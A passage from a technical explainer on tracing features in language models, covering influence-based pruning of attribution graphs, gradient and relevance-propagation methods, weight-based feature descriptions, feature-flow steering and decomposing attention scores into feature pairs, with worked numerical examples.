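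### Influence and pruning

Real graphs are too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues report about a hundred active features at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. They therefore rank the nodes by influence, a score that includes both direct and indirect connections.

First, they replace each attribution with its absolute value and divide it by the total for all connections into the same node:

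$$N_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{r} |A_{r\to t}|}$$

$N_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes directly from node $s$. Multiplying the matrix $N$ by itself gives the shares for routes with two steps, multiplying again gives those for three steps, and so on. The sum over all lengths is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because signals in the graph only go from earlier to later nodes, so no route can loop. Ameisen and colleagues measure influence on the model's output logits. In a trace from a chosen feature, the target takes their place, and the entry $B_{ts}$ is the influence of node $s$ on it.

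In the worked example, the absolute contributions to the target add up to 12.5. B and C each have a direct share of 4/12.5 = 0.32, and A has 3/12.5 = 0.24. A also supplies 0.75 of B's input, so the route through B adds 0.32 × 0.75 = 0.24 and brings A's influence to 0.48. A therefore ranks above B and C, although both have stronger direct connections to the target.

The score ignores signs, so it measures how much a node is involved, not whether it raises or lowers the target. Two routes that cancel each other both add to the score. This keeps inhibitors such as C in the graph, but a node can score highly even if it has little net effect.

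Pruning keeps the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary, a compromise between keeping important paths and producing a readable graph. A feature missing from the graph may therefore have fallen below the threshold. For long prompts, they build only part of the graph by tracing back from the most influential nodes found so far, updating the scores, and stopping when the graph reaches a chosen size.

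They also compared the scores with the results of ablations on 20 prompts. Influence was a better predictor than the direct connection of how removing a feature changes the model's output, and both were better than the feature's activation alone. For pairs of features, the rankings by influence and by measured effect had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Influence is therefore a reasonable guide to which routes to test.

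### Plain gradients and relevance propagation

Dunefsky and colleagues note that their method is equivalent to "input times gradient", an older technique that multiplies a component's activation by the gradient of the target with respect to that activation. In the frozen replacement model, this gives exact direct contributions because the connections are linear. In the original model, it gives only an approximation, because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change around the current activation, not the effect of the whole activation.

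The approximation can even have the wrong sign. Many language models use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, in their MLPs. GELU multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, a number between 0 and 1 that grows with $x$. For an input of −1, the output is about −0.16, but the slope is about −0.08, and multiplying the slope by the input gives about +0.08. The method would therefore assign the input a small positive contribution to a negative output.

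Layer-wise relevance propagation replaces the gradient with rules designed for each type of component. It starts with a relevance score at the target and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, aiming to keep the total constant. For GELU, which computes $x\,\Phi(x)$, the rule treats $\Phi(x)$ as a fixed multiplier. At $x = -1$ the multiplier is about 0.16, which gives the correct contribution of −0.16.

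Another rule deals with the products inside gated neurons. If a neuron multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, gradient times input credits each factor with the full 6, for a total of 12, whereas this rule gives each factor 3. The rules for attention and normalisation treat the attention weights and the divisors as constants, as Ameisen and colleagues do. The two approaches therefore differ mainly in how they handle the MLPs. Relevance propagation keeps the original neurons and simplifies their response, while a transcoder replaces them with learned features.

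Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, measured how much the rules help. Their reference was activation patching, which copies a component's activation from a run on a second prompt into a run on the first and records how the output changes. This needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once as

$$(n_{patch} - n_{original}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

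where $n$ is the component's activation in each run and $L$ is the measured output. RelP uses the same formula but replaces the gradient with the multiplier from relevance propagation. Both need two forward passes and one backward pass.

The test used 100 pairs of prompts for the model to complete, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to". The second prompt in each pair swapped the roles of the two names. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, estimates from plain gradients had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching, while those from RelP had a correlation of 0.956. RelP also did better across the eight models tested, with the largest gains in the MLP outputs and the residual stream. These tests measured effects on the model's output for one kind of sentence, not on a chosen internal feature.

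Integrated gradients averages the gradient over many points between a baseline, such as zero, and the actual activation. This takes more computation than a single gradient but accounts for changes in slope that a single gradient misses. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP was about as faithful as integrated gradients, without the extra computation, in a search for the features behind subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open model.

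In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) came closer to the procedure described above. They sent a vector for the correct next token backwards through a language model with its original MLPs. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they also let part of the signal flow through the calculations that set the attention weights and the neurons' gates. To test the resulting token scores, they measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell when they removed the highest-scoring input tokens, and how much of it remained when they kept only those tokens. The table gives the combined scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where higher is better.

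| Method | Completing facts | Reading comprehension | Sentiment of film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Input times gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Layer-wise Target Propagation scored highest on all three tasks, while input times gradient was hardly better than random scores on two of them. Jantsch and colleagues also scored attention heads and neurons instead of tokens. There, Layer-wise Target Propagation did better than ranking attention heads by the size of their activations when the task was completing facts (123.50 against 92.77), but worse on the task with the two names (86.87 against 92.92). The starting vector could in principle be a feature's encoder vector, but these experiments began from output tokens.

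Because plain gradients perform poorly in the original model, the accuracy of an attribution graph depends heavily on its transcoders. They make the gradient calculation exact, but only for the replacement model. Relevance propagation needs no transcoders, but it produces scores for neurons and heads, which can be harder to interpret than learned features. Researchers can also read relevance inside the model. LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution*, the documentation of a software library, describes a small Llama model predicting "dogs" at the end of a sentence about cats and dogs. The scores show that earlier mentions of both animals matter in the first layers, while the last layers rely much less on other tokens.

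### Origins in image models

Researchers were tracing single internal features back to the input years before they did so in language models. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, worked with convolutional networks, which recognise images by sliding small learned filters across them. They ran the network on an image, chose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero. They then worked back to the pixels by repeating three operations:

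- Unpooling reverses a step in which the network keeps only the largest value in each small region. The method records where each of these values was and puts the signal back there.
- Rectification sets negative parts of the signal to zero.
- Filtering applies the network's own filters in reverse.

The result, called a deconvolution, looks like a fragment of the original image and could reveal things that were hard to see in the image itself. The image patches that most activated one fifth-layer feature seemed to have little in common, but their deconvolutions highlighted the grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus checked the deconvolutions by moving a grey square across an image. The feature's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in the deconvolution. This is good evidence that the method had found the right region, but not that every detail in the deconvolution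 mattered.

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced a variant called guided backpropagation, which produced sharper pictures. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that the methods differ in how they send the signal back through a ReLU:

| Method | The signal passes if |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | the ReLU was active in the forward pass |
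| Deconvolution | the signal itself is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | both conditions hold |

Nie and colleagues proved that in a simple network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, so a clear picture can come from a network that has learned nothing. The filters that respond to a patch of the image all resemble it to some degree. Guided backpropagation removes every negative signal, so it adds these filters together with positive weights, and their sum looks like the patch. The plain gradient adds some filters and subtracts others, which leaves noise. Deconvolution behaves like guided backpropagation when the network includes pooling.

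Nie and colleagues found a similar problem in trained networks. They gave a standard image classifier a picture of a tabby cat and traced back from the scores for several classes. The plain gradient changed greatly with the class, but the pictures from deconvolution and guided backpropagation hardly changed.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this concern into two general tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the picture changes. The second compares the pictures from a normally trained network and one trained on randomly shuffled labels. A method whose picture barely changes in these tests can't be explaining what the network learned. Plain gradients passed both tests, and guided backpropagation failed both.

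With gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been given random weights, because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. But the signs of the scores had changed, and their correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that pictures from relevance propagation also kept the outline of a bird.

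Later work qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the methods that leave the gradient unmodified do respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tried to remove confounding factors from the tests and found that guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient on specially designed tasks. The failures may therefore depend partly on the task. The proof by Nie and colleagues about guided backpropagation in a random network still holds.

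The proof doesn't apply to the method of Ameisen and colleagues, which sends back a true gradient and keeps its negative values. In the worked example, the signal at C is −1. Guided backpropagation would set it to zero, deleting the token's route through C and making the token seem only to support the target.

The problem with gradient times input is more relevant, because every attribution is multiplied by the source's activation. Only active features can appear in the graph, and these usually fit the prompt whatever the target is. A graph on a prompt about money will contain features about money, so plausible labels are weak evidence that the trace has found the target's causes. The signs and sizes of the attributions are more informative. One check is to repeat the calculation with an unrelated encoder vector and see whether the same features rank highest. In the worked example, replacing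 the encoder vector (1, 2) with (2, −1) changes B's contribution from 4 to −2 and C's from −4 to 12.

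## Connections in the weights and connections used on a prompt

In the worked example, feature B contributes 4 to the target, which is its activation of 2 times the overlap of 2 between the two features' vectors. The activation changes from prompt to prompt, but the overlap is fixed after training. "The paths that activate a feature" can therefore mean the connections in the weights, which are the same for every input, or the contributions upstream features make on one input.

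### Splitting the edge formula

For a source $s$ and a target $t$ at the same token position, the direct contribution through the residual stream is

$$A_{s\to t} = f_s\,V_{st}, \qquad V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t$$

The activation $f_s$ depends on the prompt, while the virtual weight $V_{st}$ depends only on the decoder and encoder vectors. In the worked example, the virtual weights into the target are 1 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C. On a prompt where B is inactive, its virtual weight is still 2 but its contribution is zero.

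Connections through attention also depend on the head's attention weight, so a strong connection in the model's weights has almost no effect when the head attends elsewhere. Indirect routes also vary between prompts, because the route from A through B exists only when B is active.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) draws the same distinction. Its map covers every channel that the weights permit between a model's own attention heads and neurons, whereas an attribution graph covers only the channels that one prompt uses. The map needs no learned dictionary, so it has no reconstruction error, and it isn't tied to one behaviour. The main reason to want such a map is that a graph for one prompt may not apply to another.

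### Interference

Many large virtual weights have no effect on what the model does. Suppose the worked example also had a feature D, active only in cooking recipes, with decoder vector (1, 1). Its virtual weight to the target would be 3, the largest of all, so ranking features by weight alone would put D first. But if other features keep the target far below zero in recipes, D never helps to activate it.

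Such connections are called interference. They arise because the features' directions are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. But a feature in a late layer has hundreds of thousands of upstream features, and some will overlap with it much more strongly by chance.

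Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature in an 18-layer model that makes the model say the name of a game. Many of the feature's largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid this problem. On a single prompt, every inactive source drops out of the graph. An accidental overlap between two active features stays, as it should, because it changes the target's value.

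*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests ways of filtering out interference in a toy model with a 128-by-128 matrix of virtual weights. Each method ranks the weights by importance. All but the top $k$ are then set to zero, and the model's error is measured for many values of $k$. Removing weights together matters because their effects can interact. With the paper's own method, the reduced model had lower error than the original, so some of the discarded weights had been adding to the error. The paper also notes that finding better features does not remove interference, since the weights between them can still overlap.

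### Weighting connections by how features act together

Researchers can reduce interference by studying only the features that matter for a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues studied the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. Features for the numbers being added fed "lookup table" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The lookup table features fed features for the sum and also directly promoted matching answers, which in this example are numbers ending in 5.

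The lookup step is necessary because a feature applies a threshold to a sum of inputs. Consider a feature that is meant to detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. Its values before the threshold satisfy

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

because both sides add the same four inputs. If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not equal 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate feature that combines information about both numbers.

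For features in general, Ameisen and colleagues use co-activation, a measure of how often and how strongly two features are active together in a large body of text. The simpler version, expected residual attribution (ERA), averages the source's contribution over all tokens and counts it only where the target is active:

$$\mathrm{ERA}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(f_t > 0)\,f_s\big]\,V_{st}$$

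Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), the measure that helped to separate the two green features, gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_s f_t]}{\mathbb{E}[f_t]}\,V_{st}$$

The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's. Suppose the text has only three tokens:

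| Token | Target | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

For B, the weighted average is (4 × 2 + 1 × 1)/(4 + 1) = 1.8, and multiplying it by the virtual weight of 2 gives a TWERA of 3.6. D is never active with the target, so its TWERA is zero despite its larger virtual weight. When Ameisen and colleagues reordered the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top ones were interpretable. Another feature for naming games and one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated features disappeared.

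But TWERA does more than remove interference. Many connections with extremely small virtual weights get high TWERA values because the two features are often active together. The ranking then reflects the text at least as much as the weights. For example, a connection used only in computer code would score zero on a collection of novels. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object to this dependence on the text.

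TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If a feature switches the target off completely whenever it is active, the two are never active together, so its score is zero, like D's. Both formulas leave out connections that pass through attention.

### Describing a feature from its weights

Golimblevskaia and colleagues wanted descriptions that depend on neither a large dataset nor a language model to write them. Their method, WeightLens, assumes that a connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the others. It measures this with a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a connection exceeds the average:

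$$z = \frac{w - \text{average}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The method works through a model's transcoders from the first layer to the last:

1. Multiply the feature's encoder vector by every token embedding. Tokens with a z-score above the threshold become candidates for what activates the feature. The threshold is 4 for GPT-2 Small and 4.5 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
2. Calculate the virtual weights from features in earlier layers. Any feature with a z-score above 3 passes on the tokens in its own description as further candidates.
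3. Run the model on each candidate token alone, and keep only those that activate the feature.

The last step matters because the outlier rule lets a lot of noise through. If the virtual weights followed a bell curve, about 22 of the roughly 16,000 features in each earlier layer of Gemma-2-2B would exceed a z-score of 3 by chance. One feature in layer 21 responds mainly to insects that live on plants, especially larvae, but its strongest connections included a feature for questions and FAQ pages. The check removed the unrelated tokens.

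The size of a virtual weight is also an imperfect guide to its importance. Researchers have found helpful and harmful virtual weights at every size in at least one trained language model. A rule that keeps only outliers will therefore miss small but useful connections, and no later check can recover them.

A layer 20 feature for the word "all" in Gemma-2-2B shows how the steps work together. Comparing its encoder vector with the token embeddings suggested "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of these activated it. However, the layer 20 feature had an extremely strong virtual weight from a layer 18 feature, whose encoder vector clearly pointed to "All", "all" and "ALL".

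An attribution graph for "The team completed all" showed similar connections. The embedding of "all" contributed 8.91 to the layer-20 feature and 60.67 to the layer-18 feature, which contributed 8.03 to the layer-20 feature. The graph also contained edges that depended on the earlier words in the sentence. Golimblevskaia and colleagues take the shared connections as support for their outlier rule, but acknowledge that these connections might not appear in every sentence with "all".

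Testing tokens in isolation can also reject good candidates. One feature in layer 3 responds to Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. A feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted" has a strong virtual weight to it, but those words do not activate it by themselves. The only token that passed the test was "receptor", which activates the feature but describes it poorly. Only a trace on real code can show whether the connection from the plotting words helps activate the feature.

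Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens descriptions of about 250 features per layer with the labels on Neuronpedia and with descriptions from another method based on strongly activating passages. A language model scored the descriptions on several measures. WeightLens generally did as well or better on clarity, which tests whether text written from the description activates the feature, and on responsiveness, which tests whether the feature is more active on matching text than on other text. The activation-based descriptions did better on purity, which falls when the feature also responds to text that the description doesn't cover. This fits the matplotlib example, where the description missed most of what the feature does.

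WeightLens also found validated descriptions for only some features:

| Model | Features with a validated description |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.4% |

The remaining features mostly depend on context, and activation-based labels for them were also poor. WeightLens is therefore a low-compute way to identify the features that respond to particular words. For the others, a researcher needs a trace on a prompt. CircuitLens, the same paper's second method, builds descriptions from such traces.

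### Weight-based readings of SAE features

WeightLens requires transcoders, but parts of the idea also work for SAEs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* compares a feature's encoder vector with the token embeddings to find the words that activate it. It then compares the decoder vector with the matrix that produces logits to find the words the feature makes more likely. A feature counts as semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its influence is concentrated on a few tokens.

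In Llama-3.1-8B, the two comparisons identify features in different layers. Features that recognise particular input tokens are common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third, while features that promote particular output tokens are almost absent at first and make up more than half of those in the last layer. The two Gemma 2 models use the same matrix to read in tokens and to score output tokens, and in these models both comparisons identify more semantic features in the early and late layers than in the middle. Varying the cut-offs changed the exact shares but had little effect on the pattern across layers.

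In backward tracing, comparing a feature's encoder vector with the token embeddings is most useful for features near the input. A feature in the middle of Llama may still depend on particular words, but usually through other features.

The paper tests its predictions about output by removing features. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers took 100 semantic features per layer and paired each with a non-semantic feature of similar strength, active at the same position. In 88–100% of pairs, removing the semantic feature changed the score of its associated token more than removing the paired feature did. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the paired features.

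This is strong evidence for what the features write. But removing a feature can't test what it reads, and the paper acknowledges that it's the wrong test for the comparison with token embeddings. To check that comparison, a researcher would have to change the input tokens or upstream features and see whether the feature's activation changes.

### Following a feature through the layers

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, use weights to look for a feature's origins in a different way. They compare decoder vectors with decoder vectors. For a target feature in the residual stream after some layer, they look for the most similar feature at three earlier points: the residual stream before the layer, the layer's attention output and its MLP output. The similarity score for each point $P$ is

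$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \cos\big(d_t,\, d_k^{(P)}\big)$$

The scores suggest where the feature came from:

| Similarity to the previous residual stream | Similarity to the MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The feature was already there |
| High | High | The layer modified an existing feature |
| Low | High | The layer created the feature |
| Low | Low | Unclear |

Laptev and colleagues match features in neighbouring layers and chain the matches into a flow graph, because the features' meanings change too much between distant layers for a direct comparison. The method needs only the weights of trained SAEs, and no text.

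One graph for Gemma-2-2B starts from a feature for particle physics in layer 24. In most layers, the closest match is another physics feature in the layer before. At layer 7, however, a feature about detecting dark matter in the previous residual stream scores only 0.3, while a feature about datasets and classification in the MLP output scores 0.82. Laptev and colleagues suggest that the MLP added the theme of measurement here. At layer 17, the MLP output again scores higher, 0.79 against 0.48, and the theme moves towards gauge theories.

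Earlier researchers had found that strongly amplifying a feature for London made Gemma write about fashion, design and exhibitions. Another graph may explain this strange result, because the earlier-layer features that Laptev and colleagues matched to the London feature were related to fashion.

### Steering at several layers

Laptev and colleagues also used the graphs to choose features for steering. To suppress a topic, they changed the residual vector $h$ as follows:

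$$h \leftarrow h + (r-1)\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Setting $r = 0$ removes the chosen features, $r = 1$ leaves them unchanged, and higher values amplify them. The experiment aimed to keep scientific concepts out of a continuation about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. The search started with ten features from layers 3 to 24 and used flow graphs to find related ones in other layers. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rated each text from 0 to 5 for coherence and how present the topic was.

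Changing the related features in all layers up to a chosen layer worked better than changing only those in that layer. Both methods worked better than changing only the original ten features, and were less sensitive to the choice of $r$. Laptev and colleagues suggest that several small changes disturb the model less than a single large one. But the flow graphs also supplied more features to change, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of spreading the changes across layers.

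To promote a topic, they added decoder vectors to the residual stream at every token. In one version, the strength at layer $l$ was

$$s_l = s\,e^{\alpha l}$$

with a negative $\alpha$, so that later layers received less. For the topic of research methods, they used $s = 3$ and $\alpha = -0.25$, which gives a strength of 3 at layer 0, about 0.86 at layer 5 and about 0.15 at layer 12. When they steered one layer at a time, they used a strength of 8. The best result came from features in layer 5, although all ten of the original features were in layer 12 or later. They had not tuned these settings carefully. In tests on four other topics, including weddings and religion, steering several layers together usually made the topic more prominent but could make the text less coherent.

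### Does a similar direction mean a cause?

A high similarity between two features' decoder vectors means that the features write in similar directions, but it doesn't show that one activates the other. For that to happen, the downstream feature has to read what the upstream feature writes. A virtual weight measures this connection.

In the worked example, the decoder vectors of A and B are perpendicular, so their similarity is zero and a flow graph would not show a connection between them, even though A supplies most of B's activation. The same could happen whenever a layer turns one concept into another, as when a feature for an opening bracket activates a feature for text inside brackets.

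Two features can also match even if the model didn't compute one from the other. The residual stream carries a vector forward until a layer changes it, so SAEs at neighbouring layers may each learn the same direction. The match then shows that the information persisted, but not how the model first computed it.

Laptev and colleagues tested for cause by removing the matched features. They used 35 texts and three layers of Gemma-2-2B, and measured how far the target's activation fell:

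$$1 - \frac{f_t^{\,new}}{f_t^{\,old}}$$

A value of 1 means that the target became inactive. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, so similarity carries information about causes. In most cases, though, the target became inactive only when Laptev and colleagues removed all its matched predecessors. Often, when no active match was left, the target was about as likely to stay active as to become inactive. They conclude that their method misses some causes.

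Many features also had no active match to remove. In a separate test on four kinds of text, including short stories and Python code, the largest group of active features in Gemma-2-2B was "From nowhere". Laptev and colleagues think stray activations or matching errors may account for some of these features. The same feature could fall into different groups on different tokens, which a single graph drawn from the weights can't show.

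A flow graph is therefore useful for finding candidates, especially for steering, and for following a direction that persists. An attribution graph is better for finding what activated a feature on a prompt, because it accounts for what the target reads.

### Training for fewer connections

Another approach is to train transcoders so that most connections don't exist. After standard training, each feature can depend slightly on very many upstream features, and these weak effects can add up.

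One early attempt used cross-layer transcoders for the MLPs and SAEs for the attention outputs of Pythia-70M, a model with six layers. A learned mask $M$ multiplies each virtual weight by 0 or 1:

$$f_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_s M_{st}\,V_{st}\,f_s\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ sets weak inputs to zero. Training penalises each connection that stays on. The same mask applies to every prompt, so if $M_{st}$ is 0, the source can never affect the target through that connection. Accidental overlaps such as D's should therefore disappear. Unlike TWERA, the mask does not require the two features to be active together, so it can keep a strong inhibitor.

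With about 100 connections for a typical feature, many features and their strongest connections were interpretable. But reconstruction errors grew as the number of connections fell, and many features never became active. The model still needed the attention weights from the original model, so the mask did not simplify how attention determines which tokens to attend to. The paper also did not compare these connections with the largest virtual weights of ordinary transcoders, which might have been just as informative.

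Limiting connections can also conflict with how dictionaries divide up concepts. If the dictionary has no single "animal" feature, a downstream feature that responds to all animals may need separate connections to "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds of others. Adding an "animal" feature could reduce the number of connections, but an elephant would then be represented by both "elephant" and "animal", which makes accurate reconstruction harder.

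A less restrictive method penalises the rates at which downstream features change with upstream ones, so each downstream feature can depend on a different small set of upstream features for each token. This suits tracing a single prompt, but it doesn't produce a fixed map of connections that applies to every prompt. Other researchers train a language model with nearly all its weights at zero, which makes its circuits much simpler to read but doesn't explain a model that already exists.

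## Attention, reconstruction errors and silent features

An attribution graph can include every strong connection on a prompt and still miss the main reason a feature became active. The most serious omission comes from freezing the attention weights, because the graph then shows what a head copied from one token to another but not why the head attended to the source token.

### What frozen attention leaves out

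An attention head does two separate calculations. The first sets where the head attends. For the current position $q$ and each position $k$ that it can read from, the head calculates a score, given here without a constant scaling factor:

$$S_{qk} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

The vectors $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the two positions, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix. Researchers call the current position the query side and the position it reads from the key side. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

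$$a_{qk} = \frac{e^{S_{qk}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{qj}}}$$

The second calculation determines what the head copies. It multiplies each $x_k$ by another fixed matrix and adds up the results, weighted by $a_{qk}$. A standard trace follows only this calculation and treats the attention weights as constants.

On some prompts, the output depends entirely on which position the model attends to. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The features that make it say "Sally" trace directly back to features for "Sally" on the earlier token. This trace is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model copied that word rather than another.

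The same problem appears in the graph for a multiple-choice question. The model is asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answers "B". The graph leads back to the letter B in the question and to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases like these, in which frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless".

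A word can also affect the output without having a strong path to it in the graph. When the model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the attention heads attended.

### Splitting a contribution by source token

A partial remedy is to work out which head carried a contribution and from which token. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the joined outputs of all the heads in a layer. Each feature's encoder vector then has a separate slice $e_{i,h}$ for each head $h$. Apart from constants, the pre-activation of feature $i$ at position $q$ is

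$$\sum_h \sum_k a^{h}_{qk}\,\big(e_{i,h}\cdot v^{h}_k\big)$$

where $v^h_k$ is the vector that head $h$ reads from position $k$. Each term is the contribution of one source token through one head. Adding up the terms for a head gives that head's share, and adding up the terms for a token gives the token's share.

The main example is a "board" feature in a two-layer research model. If "blackboard" has appeared in the text, the feature becomes active the next time "black" appears, and the model then predicts "board". Over 10 million tokens, a single head, 1.6 (head 6 in layer 1, which is the second layer because the count starts at zero), explained 94% of the variance in the feature's value. Earlier "board" tokens accounted for most of the variance, and for more than 99.9% of it when the feature's activation was above 5.

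Kissane and colleagues also checked whether the feature activates whenever "board" is likely to come next. They wrote a sentence about fingernails on a chalkboard that stopped at "chalk". The model gave "board" a high probability, but the feature stayed inactive. It became active when "chalkboard" had appeared earlier in the sentence, which supports the idea that the feature depends on copying.

Splitting by source token can give a clearer answer than splitting by head. For a feature that is active in questions starting with "Which", three heads each explained more than 10% of the variance, so no single head accounts for it. "Which" source tokens explained more than half of the variance, and over 95% when the activation was above 2.

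Neither split explains why head 1.6 attended to "board". Kissane and colleagues identified it as an induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. That explanation comes from other research on induction heads, not from the attribution, which still treats the attention weights as constants. Their method can be repeated through earlier attention layers, but not through the MLPs.

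### Splitting the attention score into pairs of features

In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied the same idea to the score itself. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write the residual vector at each position as a sum of SAE features. Multiplying out the score then gives one term for every pair of features:

$$S_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\,f_j(x_k)\,\big(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

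A large positive term means that feature $i$ at the current position and feature $j$ at the other position together raised the score. If 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs for one head and one pair of positions, so researchers look only at the largest terms.

They also need to know which heads to examine. In an ordinary graph, an edge can cross several layers, and the signal can go through a different head in each. With 12 heads per layer, it has 13 options at every layer, including staying in the residual stream, which makes 371,293 paths over five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The procedure is then:

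1. Calculate how much of an edge each head carried. For a source $s$ and a target $t$ in the next layer, the share of head $h$ is $f_s f_t\,(d_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, d_s)\,a^h$, where $O_h V_h$ is the matrix that sets what the head copies and $a^h$ is its attention weight between the two positions.
2. Take the heads with the largest shares and split their attention scores into pairs of features.
3. Steer the features in the strongest pairs, but only where they enter the attention score, and check whether the heads attend elsewhere.

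The drawback is that the edges now pass through the original MLPs, so they are no longer linear and may apply only very close to the given prompt. The formula also uses the target's decoder vector, because in this kind of graph the SAE's encoder only measures features and isn't part of the model's computation.

Using this method, the researchers found two steps in the "Aunt Sally" example. First, heads carried information from "Aunt" to "Sally", mainly because a feature for first names at "Sally" matched a feature for titles at "Aunt". This activated a feature on "Sally" for the name of an aunt or uncle. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side of these heads, the model predicted generic names for an aunt instead of repeating "Sally".

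They had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They think later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

In the multiple-choice question, the heads that carried "B" attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. They did this to some extent regardless of what the current position contained, and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing the feature on option B and adding it to A or C affected the model's answer in a way that supported this account. Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain how the model had marked 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

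Another pair of prompts shows how a standard trace from an internal feature can mislead. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The first answer depends on a feature for plausible properties and the second on a feature for discordant statements. Traces from both features led back to features on the word "banana", with no difference that explained the opposite answers.

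Some attention heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and others when it didn't. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of the first group and lowered those of the second, while "red" and "banana" had the opposite effect. On the yellow prompt, adding one "red" feature and suppressing one "yellow" feature on the query side changed the answer to "No". The same heads also helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

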